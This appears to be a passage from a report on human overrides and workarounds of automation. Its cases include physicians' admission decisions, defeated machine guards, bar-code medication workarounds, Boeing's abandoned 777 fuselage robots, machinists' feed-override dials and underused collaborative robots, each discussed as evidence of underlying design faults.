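Investigators can sometimes detect private information that nobody wrote down. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) developed a test for this and applied it to physicians' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals' emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or bowel.

The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score, helps physicians decide whether to admit a patient with gastrointestinal bleeding. It combines nine characteristics, including pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin, into a number from 0 to 23. Alur and colleagues treated an admission as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return to the hospital within 30 days of being sent home. They compared the physicians' decisions with rules that admit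 everyone above a certain score.

| Decision rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Share of high-risk patients admitted | Share of low-risk patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

"High-risk" here means that one of the bad outcomes occurred. The physicians' decisions were correct less often than either rule's. They admitted nearly everyone, presumably because sending home a patient who is bleeding badly is a much worse mistake than an unnecessary night in hospital. But the table cannot show whether the physicians had information that the score leaves out, because they might have noticed important facts and still used them badly.

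The test looks for those facts directly. Let $X$ be the nine characteristics, $\hat{Y}$ the physician's decision and $Y$ what happened to the patient. If physicians had no useful information beyond $X$, then among patients with the same $X$, their decisions would be unrelated to the outcomes:

$$Y \perp \hat{Y} \mid X$$

The test tries to reject this hypothesis in five steps.

1. Pair up patients whose nine characteristics are identical, or as close as possible. The score cannot tell the two apart.
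2. Count the errors in the physicians' real decisions.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two patients' decisions. Then count the errors again.
4. Repeat the coin tosses many times. Alur and colleagues did so 1,000 times.
5. Work out how often the shuffled decisions had fewer errors than the real ones, deciding ties at random. This share is, in effect, the p-value.

Suppose two patients match on all nine characteristics. The physician sends one home, who stays well, and admits the other, who turns out to need urgent treatment. Swapping the decisions would have been wrong for both patients. One such pair could be luck, but if this happens often, the physicians must have been responding to something outside the nine characteristics.

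With 1,000 pairs of identical patients, swapping decisions made no difference in 956, because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. In the other 44, the real decisions were better 42 times and worse twice (p < 0.001). With 100 pairs, the split was 5 to 1 (p = 0.061), so the test needs a lot of data even when the experts are well informed.

Physicians could have known, for example, whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and are not part of the score. Such information is private only in the sense that a particular system lacks it. If the hospital added a question about blood thinners to the score, the physicians' advantage might shrink. A positive result therefore also gives engineers a reason to ask operators what information they are using.

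The test can wrongly indicate that a person has knowledge when their decision itself affects the outcome. Suppose a physician tosses a coin to decide which of two identical patients to admit, and the admitted patient has a procedure partly because he is already in the hospital. The decision would match the outcome even though it was random. Alur and colleagues think this risk is limited in their data, because a different specialist usually decides on treatment and because they could see whether discharged patients returned. But they acknowledge that the test doesn't account for decisions that change outcomes. Many overrides do change outcomes, so the test is better suited to a quality inspector who overrules a machine's classification of a part than to an operator who opens a valve, provided that a laboratory later tests every part.

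Another problem is that few cases will match closely when a system has many inputs. Alur and colleagues suggest using the algorithm's own prediction as $X$ instead. The investigator can then test whether the operator's decisions add anything to that prediction.

A test that finds no private information behind the overrides does not show that the automation works well. If a controller misuses data it already has, an operator can use the same data to override it correctly.

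### When private information is worth having

Operators can also have private information and make things worse. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, show how this happens by splitting the effect of giving a person an AI system's advice into two parts:

$$\text{loss without AI} - \text{loss with AI} = \text{value of the AI's information} - \text{cost of misusing it}$$

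*Loss* measures how bad the decisions are on average, for example by their squared error. The value of the AI's information is how much the loss would fall if the person combined the advice perfectly with what he already knew. The loss from misuse is how much higher his actual loss is than it would be with perfect use. If a forecaster's loss is 10 without the AI and would be 7 with perfect use of the advice, the value of the information is 3. If misuse adds 4, his loss with the AI is 11, and he would have been better off without it.

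The same algebra applies to overrides, with the roles reversed. An operator's intervention improves on the automation when the benefit of his private information exceeds the loss from misusing it. This assumes that the automation makes the best use of its own information. If it doesn't, the operator can also improve on it by correcting its mistakes.

Kesavan and colleagues measured something very similar for their merchants. Let $\varepsilon$ be the error in the algorithm's forecast and $\eta$ the merchant's change to it. The variance of the new error is

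$$\operatorname{var}(\varepsilon + \eta) = \operatorname{var}(\varepsilon) + \operatorname{var}(\eta) + 2\operatorname{cov}(\varepsilon, \eta)$$

A merchant's changes add variance, $\operatorname{var}(\eta)$, whether or not the merchant knows anything. They reduce the total variance only if the merchant tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low, making the covariance negative and large enough to outweigh the added variance. If the changes are typically as big as the algorithm's errors, this requires a correlation between the two below −0.5. In that case, a merchant whose correlation is −0.3 has useful information but still makes the forecasts worse. In the experiment, the changes added 2,361 to the variance and removed 4,130, a net reduction of about 1,770.

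This helps explain why overrides improved outcomes in some cases and worsened them in others. Merchants' knowledge probably added most for products with little sales history. For mature products, the algorithm had years of data, so that knowledge added less, while merchants' errors did just as much harm. The hiring managers may have learned something real in interviews, but they got little feedback on their choices, so they had no good way to tell how much weight to give it.

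Amin and colleagues also show that it matters how much information the person and the AI share. They define *overlap* as the share of the AI's information that the person already has. Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If either flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both do so using separate evidence, it is 83%. But if both saw the same shadow on the same X-ray, the second flag adds little, and a doctor who counts it as independent confirmation will be far too confident.

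In their model of people who make this mistake, AI advice always helps when overlap is low. With moderate overlap, advice from a weak system makes decisions worse, and advice from a stronger one improves them. With high overlap, the advice never helps, and it is better to let either the person or the AI decide alone, whichever is more accurate. As the AI improves, it eventually does better alone at every level of overlap, unless people learn to use it better. A company therefore needs to repeat a trial of overrides if it upgrades the system or connects it to a sensor that only the operators could read before.

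## Tracing a workaround to the fault it makes up for

A trial can show that overrides improve outcomes without showing what is wrong with the automation. To find the fault, an investigator has to work out what the operators are making up for. Workarounds are often easier to trace than overrides, because people invent them to get past a particular obstacle. US nuclear inspectors assume that a workaround points to a defect. In factories and hospitals, investigators have to check whether it does, since workers may also bypass a sound system to save time.

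### Defeated machine guards

Many factory machines have an *interlock*, a device that stops dangerous movement when someone opens a guard. In one common design, a switch on the frame detects a metal tongue attached to the guard. A worker who puts a spare tongue in the switch can run the machine with the guard open. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of the international standard ISO 14119, calls this "defeat" and lists coins, adhesive tape and wire among the everyday objects that can serve the same purpose.

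German accident insurers report that workers bypass about a third of all protective devices. The figure comes from *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006), which is based on 940 questionnaires from inspectors and safety engineers, mostly about metalworking companies. On average, these experts estimated that workers had permanently bypassed 14% of devices and temporarily bypassed another 23%. Nobody counted the devices, and the estimates could be too high if inspectors mostly visit plants with problems, or too low if workers restore the guards before an inspector arrives.

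Lüken and colleagues also had inspectors examine 202 actual cases and record the machine, the guard, the task and the operator's suggestions. These records are better evidence about causes, and they showed that operators could not use some special operating modes without bypassing a guard.

*Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published in 2024 by DGUV, the insurers' umbrella association, reports a newer survey of 839 people, mostly safety professionals. They estimated that workers bypassed safeguards on 27.2% of machines, and on 39.6% in wood and metal processing. We can't tell from this whether bypassing has risen or fallen since 2006, because the earlier figure counted devices and this one counts machines. If one of a machine's ten guards is bypassed, the new method counts the whole machine as bypassed, while the old one counts one device in ten.

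In the survey, 63.3% of respondents named troubleshooting and clearing faults among the tasks that most often lead people to bypass guards, while 52.1% named setting up and 51.1% named repair. The type of safeguard matters too. While 45.4% of respondents thought movable guards, such as interlocked doors, were frequently or permanently bypassed, only 14.9% thought the same of devices such as light barriers, which generally get in the way less. Carelessness alone would not produce such large differences between tasks and devices.

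Respondents also reported more bypassing where managers tolerated it, estimating that 33% of machines were affected, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. DGUV takes this as a sign of how much managers influence safety. But some managers may tolerate bypassing because nobody can run the machines they bought without it.

### Rating what a bypass gains

The insurers' research institute, IFA, has a method for finding which machine guards give workers a reason to bypass them. IFA's *A new app* (2018) outlines the method, ISO 14119 includes it, and IFA's *MaSeM* is the current web version. Someone who knows how to operate the machine works through four steps.

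1. List the machine's operating modes and protective devices.
2. For each device, list every task that people do in the area it protects, including setting up, cleaning and clearing faults.
3. For each task, ask whether it is permitted in the chosen mode and whether a worker can do it with the device working.
4. Rate what the worker would gain by bypassing the device, such as faster work or a better view.

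In a hypothetical packing machine, an arm pushes cartons through an enclosure. Opening the door stops the arm, and nobody can see the arm when the door is closed. The machine runs only in automatic mode. Cartons keep jamming, and a fitter has to watch the arm move to find out why.

| Task | Mode | Permitted in this mode? | Possible with the interlock working? | Gain from bypassing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
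| Packing | Automatic | Yes | Yes | None |
| Weekly cleaning | Stopped | Yes | Yes | None |
| Pulling out a stuck carton | Stopped | Yes | Yes | Saves a two-minute restart |
| Finding out why cartons jam | Automatic | No | No | Makes the moving arm visible |

A worker who bypasses the guard by leaving the door open to pull out jammed cartons saves two minutes a shift if there is one jam, and an hour if there are thirty. With thirty jams a shift, the best remedy may be to stop the jams and leave the guard as it is.

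The last row decides the assessment because, under IFA's rule, a machine is unsafe if a necessary task is not permitted or not possible with the guard working, however the assessor rates the gains. The ratings measure how tempting a bypass is. Training or supervision may persuade a worker to resist the temptation to save two minutes, but it can't make a hidden arm visible. The fitter has to bypass the interlock or leave the fault alone, so if the plant needs the machine to run, someone will eventually bypass the interlock.

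DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025), a guide for manufacturers, takes the same view of setting up. If a machine has no suitable mode for it, people will inevitably run the machine with its safeguards defeated, and the guide calls this a design shortcoming for which the manufacturer is responsible. Even so, Otto's *Checklist* (2019), written for companies that use the machines, states that disabling a guard's protective effect is not allowed even in exceptional cases.

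Scoring the incentives to bypass a safeguard can miss a problem that IFA's test would find. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* describes a tool, tried in four companies, that checks each task against 72 possible incentives and rates the probability of bypassing as low, moderate, significant or high. The tool rated unjamming a discharge conveyor inside an interlocked enclosure as high, but weekly cleaning of the same conveyor as moderate. Poor visibility was among the incentives for unjamming but not for cleaning. At another company, troubleshooting the gas flame on a coating machine had only two incentives for bypassing, convenience and the need to remove a fixed guard. The tool rated this task as significant, one level below unjamming the conveyor. If the flame has to burn during the job, the coating machine would fail IFA's test.

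Knowing which task is impossible also narrows the remedies. Otto suggests a peephole, mirror or camera where workers need to see the process. He recommends a special mode for work that must be done with the guard open. In this mode, automatic control is off, the machine runs slowly if possible, and it moves only in small steps while the worker holds down a switch. If the packing machine's cartons jam only at full speed, a slow mode will never reproduce the fault, so the fitter will still have a reason to bypass the interlock. A camera would remove that reason by showing the jam with the guard closed.

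A new operating mode would not prevent every bypass. DGUV notes that workers may also bypass a guard to put off replacing a worn part, or because they don't know another way to solve a problem. The guide also asks manufacturers to have their service staff tell the design department about any bypasses they find. Relying on service staff may be optimistic, since 21.3% of respondents in the survey had seen manufacturers' own employees defeat safeguards. But those cases are worth investigating, because a manufacturer's fitter is unlikely to lack training on the machine.

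### Bar codes on doorjambs

Hospitals use bar-code systems to check that nurses give each patient the right drug and dose at the right time. The nurse scans the drug and the patient's wristband, and a computer compares them with the patient's orders. If something doesn't match, the nurse gets an alert and can correct the mistake or override the alert and enter a reason.

For *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied five US hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses give drugs, interviewed staff, attended meetings about the system, took part in one hospital's analysis of how the process could fail, and examined a month of override records. They needed several methods because each revealed only some of the workarounds and causes.

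Nurses at four of the hospitals overrode the system for 10.3% of about 308,000 drug administrations. In more than three-quarters of these cases, the only reason they gave was that the bar code would not scan. An engineer can't tell from these records whether the label was torn or the scanner was broken.

Koppel and colleagues found 15 types of workaround. In seven of them, staff skip a step, for example by giving a drug without scanning the patient. In one, they do the steps in the wrong order, recording a drug as taken before the patient has swallowed it. The other seven involve unauthorised steps, such as scanning a copy of the patient's bar code stuck to a doorjamb or hung from a belt. They also identified 31 probable causes, which fall into five groups.

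| Kind of cause | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 11 | The scanner's battery dies |
| Task | 3 | Scanning takes longer than other methods |
| Organisation | 12 | The pharmacy sends a 10 mg tablet for a 20 mg order |
| Patient | 2 | Sterile drapes cover the wristband |
| Surroundings | 3 | The room has no wireless connection |

Some bar codes were unreadable because a label covered them, reminding staff to scan the bar code.

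An investigator needs to trace each case separately, sometimes through several steps, because the same workaround can have many of the causes in this list. Giving a drug without scanning it, for instance, was linked to 19 of the 31.

A nurse may leave the computer cart in the hallway and carry only the scanner into the room to scan the patient's wristband. If the drug is for somebody else, the alert appears on the cart, where the nurse can't see it. Telling nurses to take the cart with them would leave the causes in place. Some carts were too big for the rooms, and others stayed plugged into sockets in the hallway, probably in part because their batteries were unreliable. After some batteries failed, staff kept the equipment charging continually, which made the batteries fail sooner. One hospital system eventually replaced the batteries in all its machines. A hospital that also had oversized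 carts would need a second repair, though putting the alert on the scanner itself might solve both problems.

The study indicates what nurses lose by bypassing the check, though it did not measure how often workarounds harmed patients. In one year, 23,828 alerts at the four hospitals apparently led staff to change what they were doing, for example by finding the correct drug or patient. A nurse who scans a copy on the doorjamb may have a good reason, such as a wristband that the patient has chewed. But the computer then confirms a match and logs no override, even though nobody has scanned the person in the bed. A nurse with several patients' copies on her belt can also scan the wrong one.

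Bar-code workarounds have outlasted the equipment in that study. Outpatient Surgery's *Ideas That Work* (2024) reports that ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, listed them among its top ten concerns for 2024.

### A planning system with no way to report a wrong drawing

A system can also lack a channel for information that workers need to pass on. In 2018, an ethnographer spent two weeks at a German metalworking firm with about 130 employees, following ten of them at work. Office staff scheduled orders in a planning system, printed them with the technical drawings and carried them down to the production hall. Machine operators used a terminal to send back the setup time, the production time and the number of parts made. They had no way to report an error in a drawing through the system.

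Operators instead reported corrections on sticky notes attached to the drawings, which then lay on a cabinet in the office upstairs, often for hours. For urgent problems, the planning staff put out a yellow card like a football referee's, so that an assistant would notice and take the drawing to an engineer. The workaround almost specifies the missing function, which is a way to send a correction from the machine to the engineers and mark it as urgent.

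One operator took a more drastic step when he noticed a serious error in the drawing for an urgent job. He avoided machining the affected areas, then he and his team told the planner that the part was ruined. The planner lost more than two hours trying to organise a replacement before the operator admitted the truth. By then the engineers and the plant manager had heard about the drawing, and managers later discussed how to make sure that jobs got the correct drawings.

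Other workarounds at the firm had a different cause. Operators sometimes left out the set-up time or "forgot" to log a job. They considered the standard times unrealistic, and at least one resented that office staff could watch the hall through a row of windows. A button for reporting wrong drawings would not address either complaint. Operators who hid their real set-up times also withheld the figures that could have shown the standard times were wrong.

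*Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014) treats such behaviour as a process. Several interacting factors determine whether people consider a workaround and how they carry it out, and the process sometimes ends in a larger planned change to the system. At the metalworking firm, that would mean building the yellow card into the software. When the ethnographer presented the findings there six months later, employees confirmed that they used workarounds between the office and the hall and gave more examples. This supports the description of this firm, though other firms may differ.

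### Workarounds with and without a failure behind them

Most studies of hospital workarounds look at their causes and don't establish whether patients are worse off. Tucker, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *When do workarounds help or hurt patient outcomes?*, tested this with a survey of more than 4,000 nurses in 63 US hospitals. The nurses reported how often their units used workarounds, such as taking supplies from another unit, and how often they met *operational failures*, meaning breakdowns in the supply of materials, equipment or internal services. The researchers compared the answers with audits of pressure injuries (bedsores) among more than 21,000 patients on 262 units.

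They distinguish four ways in which a unit can deal with problems.

| | Many workarounds | Few workarounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Many operational failures** | Fire-fighting: staff keep care going despite the failures | Apathetic: patients wait for care |
| **Few operational failures** | Process-avoiding: staff cut corners or lack clear procedures | Process-focused: staff follow procedures that work |

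Tucker and colleagues expected units with more workarounds to have more pressure injuries, but found no such link overall. They found one only when they accounted for operational failures. Among units with few failures, those with more workarounds had more injuries. This fits the idea that a workaround does more harm when there is no fault for it to make up for.

The result is a correlation, and a badly run unit might have both more workarounds and more bedsores for other reasons. It also doesn't show that workarounds are safe on units with many failures. Borrowing a dressing from the next ward may well prevent a bedsore, but scanning a bar code on a doorjamb risks giving a drug to the wrong patient, and an audit of bedsores would not detect that error.

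The study gives investigators a reason to record failures alongside workarounds. If nurses borrow supplies mainly on days when their own store has run out, the hospital should look at its deliveries. If they borrow just as often when the store is full, the cause may be habit or a store too far from the beds.

A workaround can reveal a real fault and still be dangerous. The fitter who bypasses the packing machine's interlock is responding to a design error, but the arm can still crush his hand. He may misjudge the danger. In the 202 cases that Lüken and colleagues analysed, operators rated the added hazard much lower than inspectors did. If he leaves the interlock bypassed, he also endangers colleagues who don't know about it. According to DGUV, 36.8% of respondents from companies that tolerated bypassing reported an accident caused by it, about twice the share in companies that did not tolerate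 it.

Management therefore has to decide what to do about the workaround until the fault is repaired. Banning it may achieve little if the obstacle remains, and Koppel and colleagues warn that repeating the rules or adding new ones may not reduce workarounds. Allowing it exposes people to a known danger. IFA holds that a machine with a high incentive for bypassing must not go into service. A plant that already depends on such a machine may be able to fit a camera or mirror long before the manufacturer can supply a new operating mode.

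## Robots abandoned or restricted in aircraft plants and factories

A company may stop using a machine whose faults it cannot repair. In 2019, Boeing began removing the robots that assembled two of the three fuselage sections of its 777 airliner, and mechanics took back part of the work. Managers made the decision, and the mechanics who complained most had little chance to override anything, so the case is not simply one of skilled workers being proved right about a bad machine.

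### What Boeing wanted from the robots

A 777 fuselage section consists of curved metal panels held together by thousands of fasteners. Mechanics used to stand on both sides of the panels and install the fasteners by hand, a repetitive job that AIN (2015) describes as hard on the shoulders. According to Mobility Engineering's *Boeing Reveals Innovative Method of Building 777 Fuselages*, Boeing said that more than half of the injuries on the 777 programme happened in this phase of production.

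Boeing's published fastener counts are not a good guide to how much its 777 robots did. In a press release, Boeing (2014) announced that robots would drill the holes and install about 60,000 fasteners. A later company page, *777 Quality Information*, puts the number at about 50,000. *Boeing's struggle with 777 assembly robots adds to Everett production snarl* (Gates, September 2016) reported that the goal was for the robots to do the hardest 20% of the fastening in each section. That would be about 12,000 fasteners if the total was 60,000. At the time, Boeing was still adding rivet types one at a time.

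Mechanics first moved 14 large panels onto a cradle, lined up the holes that suppliers had drilled, and tacked the panels together with temporary fasteners. The cradle then rolled to four robots working in two pairs, one on the upper half of the section and one on the lower. In each pair, the outside robot inserted a rivet while the inside robot flattened the other end. Mechanics then installed the remaining fasteners by hand, including those in places the robots could not easily reach.

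### Faults and disputed causes

Boeing's 777 robots needed every panel to be in the right position. Jason Clark, the Boeing vice president in charge of 777 production, told HeraldNet that the company had learned how much the old method relied on mechanics adjusting as they went (*Boeing’s automated 777 production system is back on track*, 2017). A mechanic could compensate for a slightly crooked panel, but a robot might drill in the wrong place. Early on, positioning the panels could put production two days behind schedule.

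Boeing also had to remove several hundred rivets that the robots had installed too imprecisely on one sharply curved part of the skin. Johnsson and Shukovsky (2019) report in *Boeing Sends In the Humans After Robots Botch 777 Jet Assembly* that Boeing struggled to keep the inside and outside robots moving in sync. Boeing does not mention this problem on its own page.

In another case, the robots scored a panel so badly that Boeing had to replace it. Clark blamed the operator. He said somebody had made a small change to the software and then run the robots without first checking the change in simulation. Boeing later added checks to prevent a repeat, so it evidently saw a fault in its procedures as well as in the operator.

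The main dispute was over the cause of unfinished work. Final-assembly mechanics told Gates that fuselage sections reached them with hundreds of incomplete jobs, and they blamed the robots. Boeing's executives said the robots were not the major cause. They pointed to parts shortages, including those from a nearly six-week strike at a supplier, and noted that the robots were building a section for only every other airplane. Some of the work left unfinished in the robot building was manual, and mechanics found it slow and difficult in the new setting.

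Both sides may have been partly right. The final-assembly mechanics knew what was missing when a section arrived, but they could not easily tell whether a robot, a colleague or a late delivery was responsible. Clark conceded that the new system had added to the backlog.

Boeing data reported by HeraldNet also favoured the robots, showing about one-tenth as many repairs after accidents in the robot building as on the traditional line. But the article does not give the number of sections built in each place, and if the traditional line had built ten times as many, the accident rates would have been about the same. Some workers said hardly a week went by without somebody crashing a robot into an airplane, which Clark called an exaggeration.

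### Who gave up on the robots

In mid-2019, Boeing began replacing the robots on the forward and aft sections with *flex tracks*. Mechanics attach flexible rails to the outside of the fuselage, and a computer-controlled drill travels along them to make the holes. The mechanics then insert the fasteners by hand. Johnsson and Shukovsky describe four years of trial and error. The Seattle Times counted six, according to Daily Kos' *Boeing retires robot assemblers in favor of human machinists* (2019). The two probably count from different years, since Boeing began planning the switch to robots in 2013 and used them in production from 2015.

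Under Boeing's policy, an unfinished fuselage moved down the line on schedule, and whoever received it had to finish the job. Final-assembly mechanics did so by working long overtime, with two days off a month. They spoke to the newspaper anonymously because they feared retribution. Because the mechanics had not switched the robots off or refused the sections, an investigator would have no record of overrides, only complaints and a large amount of extra work.

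The complaints that Gates reported also came less than a year after Boeing had fully introduced the system, so some of the trouble could have been the usual early problems of new equipment. Boeing did fix part of it. The company gave up on the system almost three years later, but that doesn't show that the mechanics had identified the right causes in 2016.

Boeing's decision to abandon the robots is better evidence about the robots than about the mechanics' judgment. The company had promoted the system publicly and spent years on it, so it had reasons to continue, but it gave up because, in its experience, flex tracks were more reliable and produced higher quality. However, a company also weighs cost and delivery dates, and its decision covers the whole system, while an investigator could check the mechanics' overrides hole by hole.

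A Boeing spokesman also said that the flex tracks needed less manual work than the robots had. This is surprising because mechanics now insert the fasteners themselves. Perhaps finishing and repairing the robots' work had taken up much of the labour they were supposed to save. Boeing planned no change in total staffing, so the switch was probably not meant to protect or cut jobs.

### What Boeing kept

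Boeing kept the pre-drilled alignment holes and the robots on the middle section of the fuselage, so it did not fully return to its pre-2015 methods. The differences between the fuselage sections give some indication of where the robots were poorly suited to the work.

| | Forward and aft sections | Middle section |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | Pairs, one inside and one outside | Outside only |
| Fasteners installed by robots | Included one-piece rivets, which need work on both sides at once | Two-sided fasteners, with collars that mechanics added from inside |
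| From 2019 | Drills on flexible tracks, fasteners inserted by mechanics | Robots kept |

In both arrangements that survived, a machine works on the outside and people work on the inside. This suggests that automated drilling caused less of the trouble than having two robots complete a rivet together through panels whose position varied. Boeing had already replaced rivets with a threaded pin in some areas where the robots performed poorly, which fits this explanation.

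The comparison is imperfect because the sections also differ in shape and Boeing used a different model of robot in the middle. Boeing had also redesigned parts of the build around easier fasteners before it chose flex tracks. It credits both changes for the improvement in quality but gives no error rates that would separate their effects.

The original goal seems to have been sound, since drilling through metal is one of the most physically demanding parts of the job and a machine still does it. In the earlier terms for misaligned automation, the robots fell short on information (where each panel actually was) and on their way of working. A company that concluded only that "automation failed" would have given up machine drilling too, even though it worked.

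### Machine tools with an override dial

Machinists in aerospace shops could override their machines more directly. A *numerically controlled* machine tool cuts metal by following a program, which in the early decades came on punched tape. The US Air Force paid for much of the early development because aircraft need parts with complicated curves. The program sets the *feed*, how fast the tool advances through the metal, and the *speed*, how fast the cutter or the part spins. Many of these machines have dials that let the machinist scale the programmed values up or down.

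If a program takes 20 minutes to cut a part, setting the feed dial to 70% lengthens the cut to about 29 minutes. Over an eight-hour shift, ignoring loading time, output falls from 24 parts to about 17, so a manager who sees the dial at 70% all day will want to know why.

One explanation for these overrides is that the program is wrong. The programmer works in an office and has to assume that the metal has a certain hardness and the tool is reasonably sharp. The machinist can hear the tool begin to chatter and may know that this batch of castings is harder than the last. Slowing the machine then saves the part and perhaps the tool, and the machinist does so using information the programmer didn't have.

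The historian David Noble, in *Forces of Production* (1984), linked the dials to a struggle over who controlled the work. He argued that managers favoured numerical control partly because it moved decisions from machinists to programmers. On this reading, the dial gave machinists back some control over the pace. They had a reason to use it even when the program was good, since management might shorten the time allowed for a job if a machinist always ran at full feed.

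Noble's explanation of why managers chose the technology is open to dispute. He contrasted the technology with *record-playback*, in which a machine recorded a machinist's movements while he made the first part and then repeated them. That method depended on the machinist's skill, but somebody had to make the first part by hand, which was a serious drawback for shapes too complicated to cut that way. Managers could have preferred programs for that reason and also welcomed the extra control.

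If machinists use the dial to correct programs, its setting should vary with the material, the age of the tool and the program. If they use it to protect the pace of work, the setting should vary with the pay scheme or with whether somebody is timing the job. A dial that stays at 70% for every part fits either explanation, because programmers might set every feed too high. In that case, a shop could cut some parts at 70% and others at 100%, in random order, with the machinist free to stop any cut that looked dangerous. If scrap and tool wear were the same at both settings, bad programs would be an unlikely explanation.

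The remedies differ too, because rewriting the programs would not persuade machinists to speed up if they expected to lose by it, and a new pay agreement would not make a hard casting easier to machine. A shop may have both problems at the same machine, as with process controllers that operators leave in manual mode.

### Collaborative robots that work alone

A *collaborative robot*, or cobot, is usually an arm with limits on its force and speed so that people can work near it without a safety cage. Manufacturers promote cobots as cheap, easy to reprogram and able to share tasks with a worker. In the factories researchers have visited, people mostly set them up for one fixed job and let them run on their own.

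*Zooming in on the Impact of Collaborative Robot Arms in Manufacturing Workplaces* (Wolffgramm, Corporaal and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 36 managers and operators at 15 small and medium-sized Dutch manufacturers. Six of the firms used a collaborative robot arm, or cobot, for welding, and four used one to load and unload other machines. Typically, the operator put parts in fixed positions, started a program and went to do something else. Six firms used their cobot for no more than three products.

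The cost of changing the program explains much of this. If reprogramming takes time $T$ and the cobot saves $s$ of labour on each part, the change pays off only when the number of parts $n$ satisfies

$$n > \frac{T}{s}$$

With hypothetical values of eight hours and one minute, the firm needs to make more than 480 parts to save time overall. Batches at the Dutch firms ranged from 10 to 4,000. A new product may also need new moulds or fixtures, which raise the threshold. When one manager asked himself whether it was worth the investment, he concluded, "Often, the answer is no." An operator who does a small batch by hand under these conditions is making the same calculation, but a simple count of robot use would not distinguish that operator from one who is averse to algorithms.

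Some operators kept using a cobot that was slower than they were. At all four firms with machine-loading cobots, operators estimated that they could do the loading more efficiently themselves. One of these firms had slowed its cobot down to make it more stable. But the cobot freed the operator for other work and could keep running after he went home. The firms wanted more output from a limited number of people, so judging the cobots only on speed would have wrongly made them look like a mistake.

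Cobots at nine of the firms regularly stood idle, but little of this was because workers rejected them. At five firms, operators were too far away or too busy to notice that the cobot had stopped. At three, including one of those five, customers had not reordered the few products the cobot could handle. Wolffgramm and colleagues could not establish the cause at the remaining two. A low service factor for these robots would therefore be weak evidence of disuse.

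The study covers only firms whose cobot had been in production for at least six months, so it can't show how many other firms had abandoned theirs. The operators studied were also more inclined to trust the cobot too much than too little. At nine firms they monitored it less over time, and at seven they inspected fewer products than before it was introduced.

### Surroundings rebuilt for the robot

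*The Social Impact of a Robot Co-Worker in Industrial Settings*, an older American study by Sauppé and Mutlu, shows how a flexible robot can end up in a rigid job. The researchers visited three factories that had owned a Baxter, a two-armed robot with a screen for a face, for four to eight months. They spent one to four days at each site and interviewed six managers, eight maintenance workers and three operators.

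Maintenance staff had expected Baxter to sense its surroundings. It could not do so quickly and reliably enough, so they gradually built a fixed, predictable workspace around it and made little use of its sensing features. One of them said the robot was easy to program and that "it's the precision of everything else" that was difficult. This workaround by the people responsible for the robot points to a specific missing ability. It would not appear as an override, because the robot then ran its program as intended.

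The operators who worked beside Baxter called it a friend or work partner, while maintenance staff and managers called it error-prone. Operators could not always watch the robot while doing their own jobs, so they learned to recognise faults by sound. One said that if it had been quiet for too long, she knew something was wrong. An investigator who asked only whether operators liked the robot would have missed both the faults and the extra monitoring.

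*Working with Bounded Collaboration* (Cheon, Schneiders and Skov, 2022) draws on visits to two factories in Denmark, 14 interviews and 115 case studies published by robot manufacturers. A project engineer said that most set-ups of collaborative robots (cobots) had turned out to be "a robot standing alone", doing work that an ordinary industrial robot could have done. At one factory, a welder used to clamp metal rings together, weld them and turn the table herself. With the cobot, she clamped the parts, checked the settings, pressed start and waited behind a curtain for a minute or more.

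Cheon and colleagues argue that such workers lose part of their identity as welders and become the robot's supporters. That would give them a reason to resist even a cobot that welds well. But the evidence that they do resist is weak, because the case studies are marketing material about successful installations and only two of the people interviewed were production workers. A manager at the same factory said older colleagues doubted the cobot at first but later did not want to work without it. One, aged 63, had reportedly decided to put off retirement for two years.

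### Automating the job that workers liked

Workers and managers can also disagree about which job to automate. Welfare, Hallowell and colleagues, in *Consider the Human Work Experience when Integrating Robotics in the Workplace*, interviewed 50 assembly workers at a large American plant that had an "underutilized" Baxter robot. Managers considered delivering materials by hand their biggest problem, because delays held up production. Workers wanted that delivery job more than any other in the factory, because it let them move around, talk to people and vary their tasks. They did want robots to transport large pallets of sheet metal, which is dangerous.

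If the plant had automated all deliveries and workers had then avoided the robots, engineers might have searched the robots for a nonexistent fault. Fear for jobs could have had the same effect, since more than half of those interviewed brought up job losses. The study does not explain why the plant's Baxter was underused, so its underuse should not be attributed to either motive. The employer chose the participants, and the interviews lasted about ten minutes at most.

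Sometimes the designers do not know enough about the job. Charalambous, Fletcher and Webb (2013), in *Human-Automation Collaboration in Manufacturing*, interviewed operators, engineers, system designers and managers at a company that was automating a manual process. They wanted to learn what would help or hinder robots that share work with people. They found no such installations in industry yet, so they studied a more conventional project. One barrier was that the system integrator, the firm that designs and installs the automation, might not understand how much the manual process varied. Involving shop-floor workers helped because they knew the process and came to regard the new system as their own.

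This closely resembles what Clark said about the 777, where the variation went unnoticed as long as mechanics compensated for it. Charalambous and colleagues studied only one case, and they report what people said about the project, not how often anybody overrode the machine. Still, the finding suggests an easy precaution. Before automating a job, engineers can record every adjustment workers make over a few weeks, and treat each one as something that either the machine or a person will still have to do.

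The limits in these studies apply to particular machines. Baxter came out in 2012, and the Dutch cobots repeated prewritten programs for parts in known positions. Curzi, Callari and Lohse write in *Middle managers' agency in shaping socially disruptive technologies* (June 2026) that advances in sensing and AI are giving such robots more awareness of their situation and more autonomy. A robot that could detect and correct for a crooked panel would remove one reason for the rigid workspaces. One that learned a new part in minutes would make much smaller batches worthwhile, though neither ability would determine who gets the delivery job.

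## Why a low override rate does not show that a system is sound

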